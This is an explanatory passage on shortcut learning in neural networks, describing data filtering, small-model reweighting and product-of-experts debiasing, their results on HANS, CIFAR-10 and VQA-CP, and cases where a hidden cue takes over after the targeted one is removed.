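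Tests on other data are a better guide to what the filter removed. On HANS, which tests for the word-overlap rule, a RoBERTa trained on 182,000 filtered SNLI examples got 94%, 46% and 39% of the three kinds of conflict case right, compared with 88%, 28% and 22% after training on the full dataset and 57%, 20% and 14% after training on a random sample of 182,000. Scores on the last kind varied a lot between runs, but the pattern suggests that many of the discarded examples had taught the overlap rule.

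The results were less favourable for images. The researchers kept the least predictable 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested a network on a separate set of unusually difficult photographs. It scored 10.4% after training on the filtered data, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on everything. Losing the other 60% of the examples hurt performance more than removing any shortcuts helped.

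### Using a small model to train a large one

If a small model can learn only shortcuts, the examples it gets right are the ones that would teach a large model the same shortcuts. Several training methods rely on this assumption, a practical counterpart to simplicity bias. The small model usually receives the whole input, so it can detect cues that combine several parts.

Dagaev and colleagues use a two-stage version. They first train a low-capacity network and record the probability *p* it gives to each training image's correct label. When they train the large network, they multiply each image's loss by 1 − *p*, then divide by the sum of these weights in the batch. An image that the small network labels correctly with 98% confidence gets a weight of 0.02 before that division. One with 60% confidence gets 0.40, so it counts 20 times as much.

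They tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, with a planted shortcut in 30% of the training images. In one experiment, the shortcut was a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. In another, it was a faint pattern of noise over the whole image. The small network had one convolutional layer with four filters, followed by a classification layer, and the large one was a 56-layer ResNet.

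After ordinary training, the large network was very accurate when the shortcut pointed to the right class and did badly when the shortcut pointed to the wrong one. After weighted training, its accuracy was similarly high in both cases and on pictures without a shortcut. An 11-layer network of a different design showed the same pattern.

A control experiment shows why the first network has to be small. When the weights came from another copy of the large network, training worked much less well. The researchers tested whether a simple classifier could use the weights alone to identify which images contained the shortcut. When the shortcut was a coloured line, the classifier was right 91.5% of the time with the small network's weights and 70.0% with the large network's. The second result is no better than labelling every image "no shortcut", since 70% of the images had none. The large network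 had learned both kinds of image so well that its confidence could not be used to tell them apart.

### The same idea in language

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) paired BERT, which has 110 million weights, with TinyBERT, which has about 4 million. They trained TinyBERT on MultiNLI and froze its weights. They then trained BERT in a product of experts, which adds the two models' outputs before calculating the loss. After training, they used BERT alone.

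The effect is clearest with two labels. Each example pushes BERT's output toward the correct label with a strength of 1 minus the probability that BERT and TinyBERT combined give that label. When BERT is undecided, the strength is 0.05 if TinyBERT gives the correct label 95%, and 0.95 if TinyBERT gives it 5%. BERT therefore learns mostly from the examples that TinyBERT gets confidently wrong.

Those mistakes looked like the result of known shortcuts. The researchers sorted 1,000 of them by hand. In 43%, TinyBERT had answered "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had answered "entailment" and the sentences shared at least five words. But the researchers were looking for cues that others had already reported, and they don't say how common these features are among the examples TinyBERT got right.

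| | MultiNLI | HANS, overlap rule right | HANS, overlap rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |

TinyBERT almost always followed the overlap rule, and BERT followed it most of the time. Teaching BERT to correct TinyBERT's mistakes more than doubled its accuracy on cases where the rule was wrong. This is good evidence that the two models shared the cue and that BERT had learned it from examples TinyBERT could solve. But part of the gain came from BERT answering "entailment" less often overall, which lowered its accuracy by 17 points on cases where the rule was right. Its overall accuracy on HANS rose only from about 62% to 69%.

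In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) train the small and large models together. The small model has an extra loss, which encourages simple patterns to be learned by the small model rather than the large one. The method also pushes the two models to be independent once the label is known, so that they don't both learn the same pattern. On VQA-CP, the rearranged set of questions about pictures, this raised a large model's accuracy from 57.7% to 68.4%. A comparison method designed with knowledge of the cue reached 70.3%. The gain on HANS was smaller, from 61.0% to 64.4%.

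In a synthetic test modelled on the code words of Feng and colleagues, the colours of several stripes together revealed a digit's class. The method raised accuracy from 88.8% to 92.4% when the cue was scrambled. Clark and colleagues used examples resembling the tests to choose one of the method's settings, so the gains may be somewhat smaller for a cue that nobody has identified.

### When the small model learns the task

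All these methods fail if the small model solves examples by their core features, because the methods then steer the large model away from the task. Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a model of 41 million weights, still less than half the size of BERT. BERT's accuracy rose to 97% on the HANS conflict cases, but it fell to 3% on the cases where the overlap rule was right and to 28% on MultiNLI, below the 33% expected from guessing. The smaller model had learned so much of the task that training BERT to correct its mistakes made BERT unlearn the task.

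Clark and colleagues had the same problem when they trained the small model separately and froze it. The large model always did poorly, sometimes not much better than chance. They also found that a small model can learn simple patterns that are legitimate. In visual question answering, the words "How many" are enough to show that the answer is a number, and a large model trained to avoid whatever the small one has learned may lose this pattern. They therefore let the small model rule out very unlikely answers at test time, which accounts for 2.3 points of the 68.4%.

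The difficulty of the task also matters. In experiments by Dagaev and colleagues, weighting helped less when the two classes were easy to tell apart, as with frogs and ships. The small network had probably learned something about the frogs and ships themselves, as well as the planted line. Dagaev and colleagues know of no procedure that guarantees a suitable size for the small network, so choosing one requires a judgment about how hard the real task is.

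### When another cue takes over

A method that removes exactly the right cue may still leave a model relying on a different one. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six tasks with two independent cues each. They trained BERT against one cue and treated the other as hidden. They supplied the targeted cue's predictions directly instead of using a small model to find the cue, so the identification was perfect.

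One of their methods was reweighting, using the same formula as Dagaev and colleagues. As intended, it stopped the targeted cue from influencing the answers. The table shows what happened to the hidden cue. Reliance is the probability that the model's answer agrees with the cue, so 0.5 means no influence and 1 means that the model always follows it.

| Task | Reliance on hidden cue, ordinary | Reliance on hidden cue, reweighted | Accuracy without cues, ordinary | Accuracy without cues, reweighted |
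|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.53 | 0.59 | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 0.61 | 0.90 | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Check a sum for divisibility | 0.69 | 1.00 | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.75 | 1.00 | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Apply "and" and "or" | 0.64 | 0.90 | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Resolve pronouns by common sense | 0.73 | 1.00 | 50.2% | 51.1% |

Reliance on the hidden cue rose in every task, much as the networks of Scimeca and colleagues turned to scale when colour was no longer available. Where BERT could not learn the task at all, it followed the hidden cue completely. But the hidden cue also gained influence in the "and" and "or" task, which BERT could do perfectly.

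Product of experts had similar effects. A third method, which lowers a model's confidence on examples whose labels the targeted cue predicts, reduced reliance on the hidden cue in three of the six tasks, so the shift isn't inevitable. These artificial datasets have only two cues, and real ones may have many more.

A developer who tested only the targeted cue would have seen a complete success. Ravichander and colleagues also tried datasets in which the targeted cue was the only shortcut. On these, reweighting clearly improved accuracy in just one task, comparing two numbers, where it rose from 86.7% to 95.5%. On divisibility, BERT remained at 50%.
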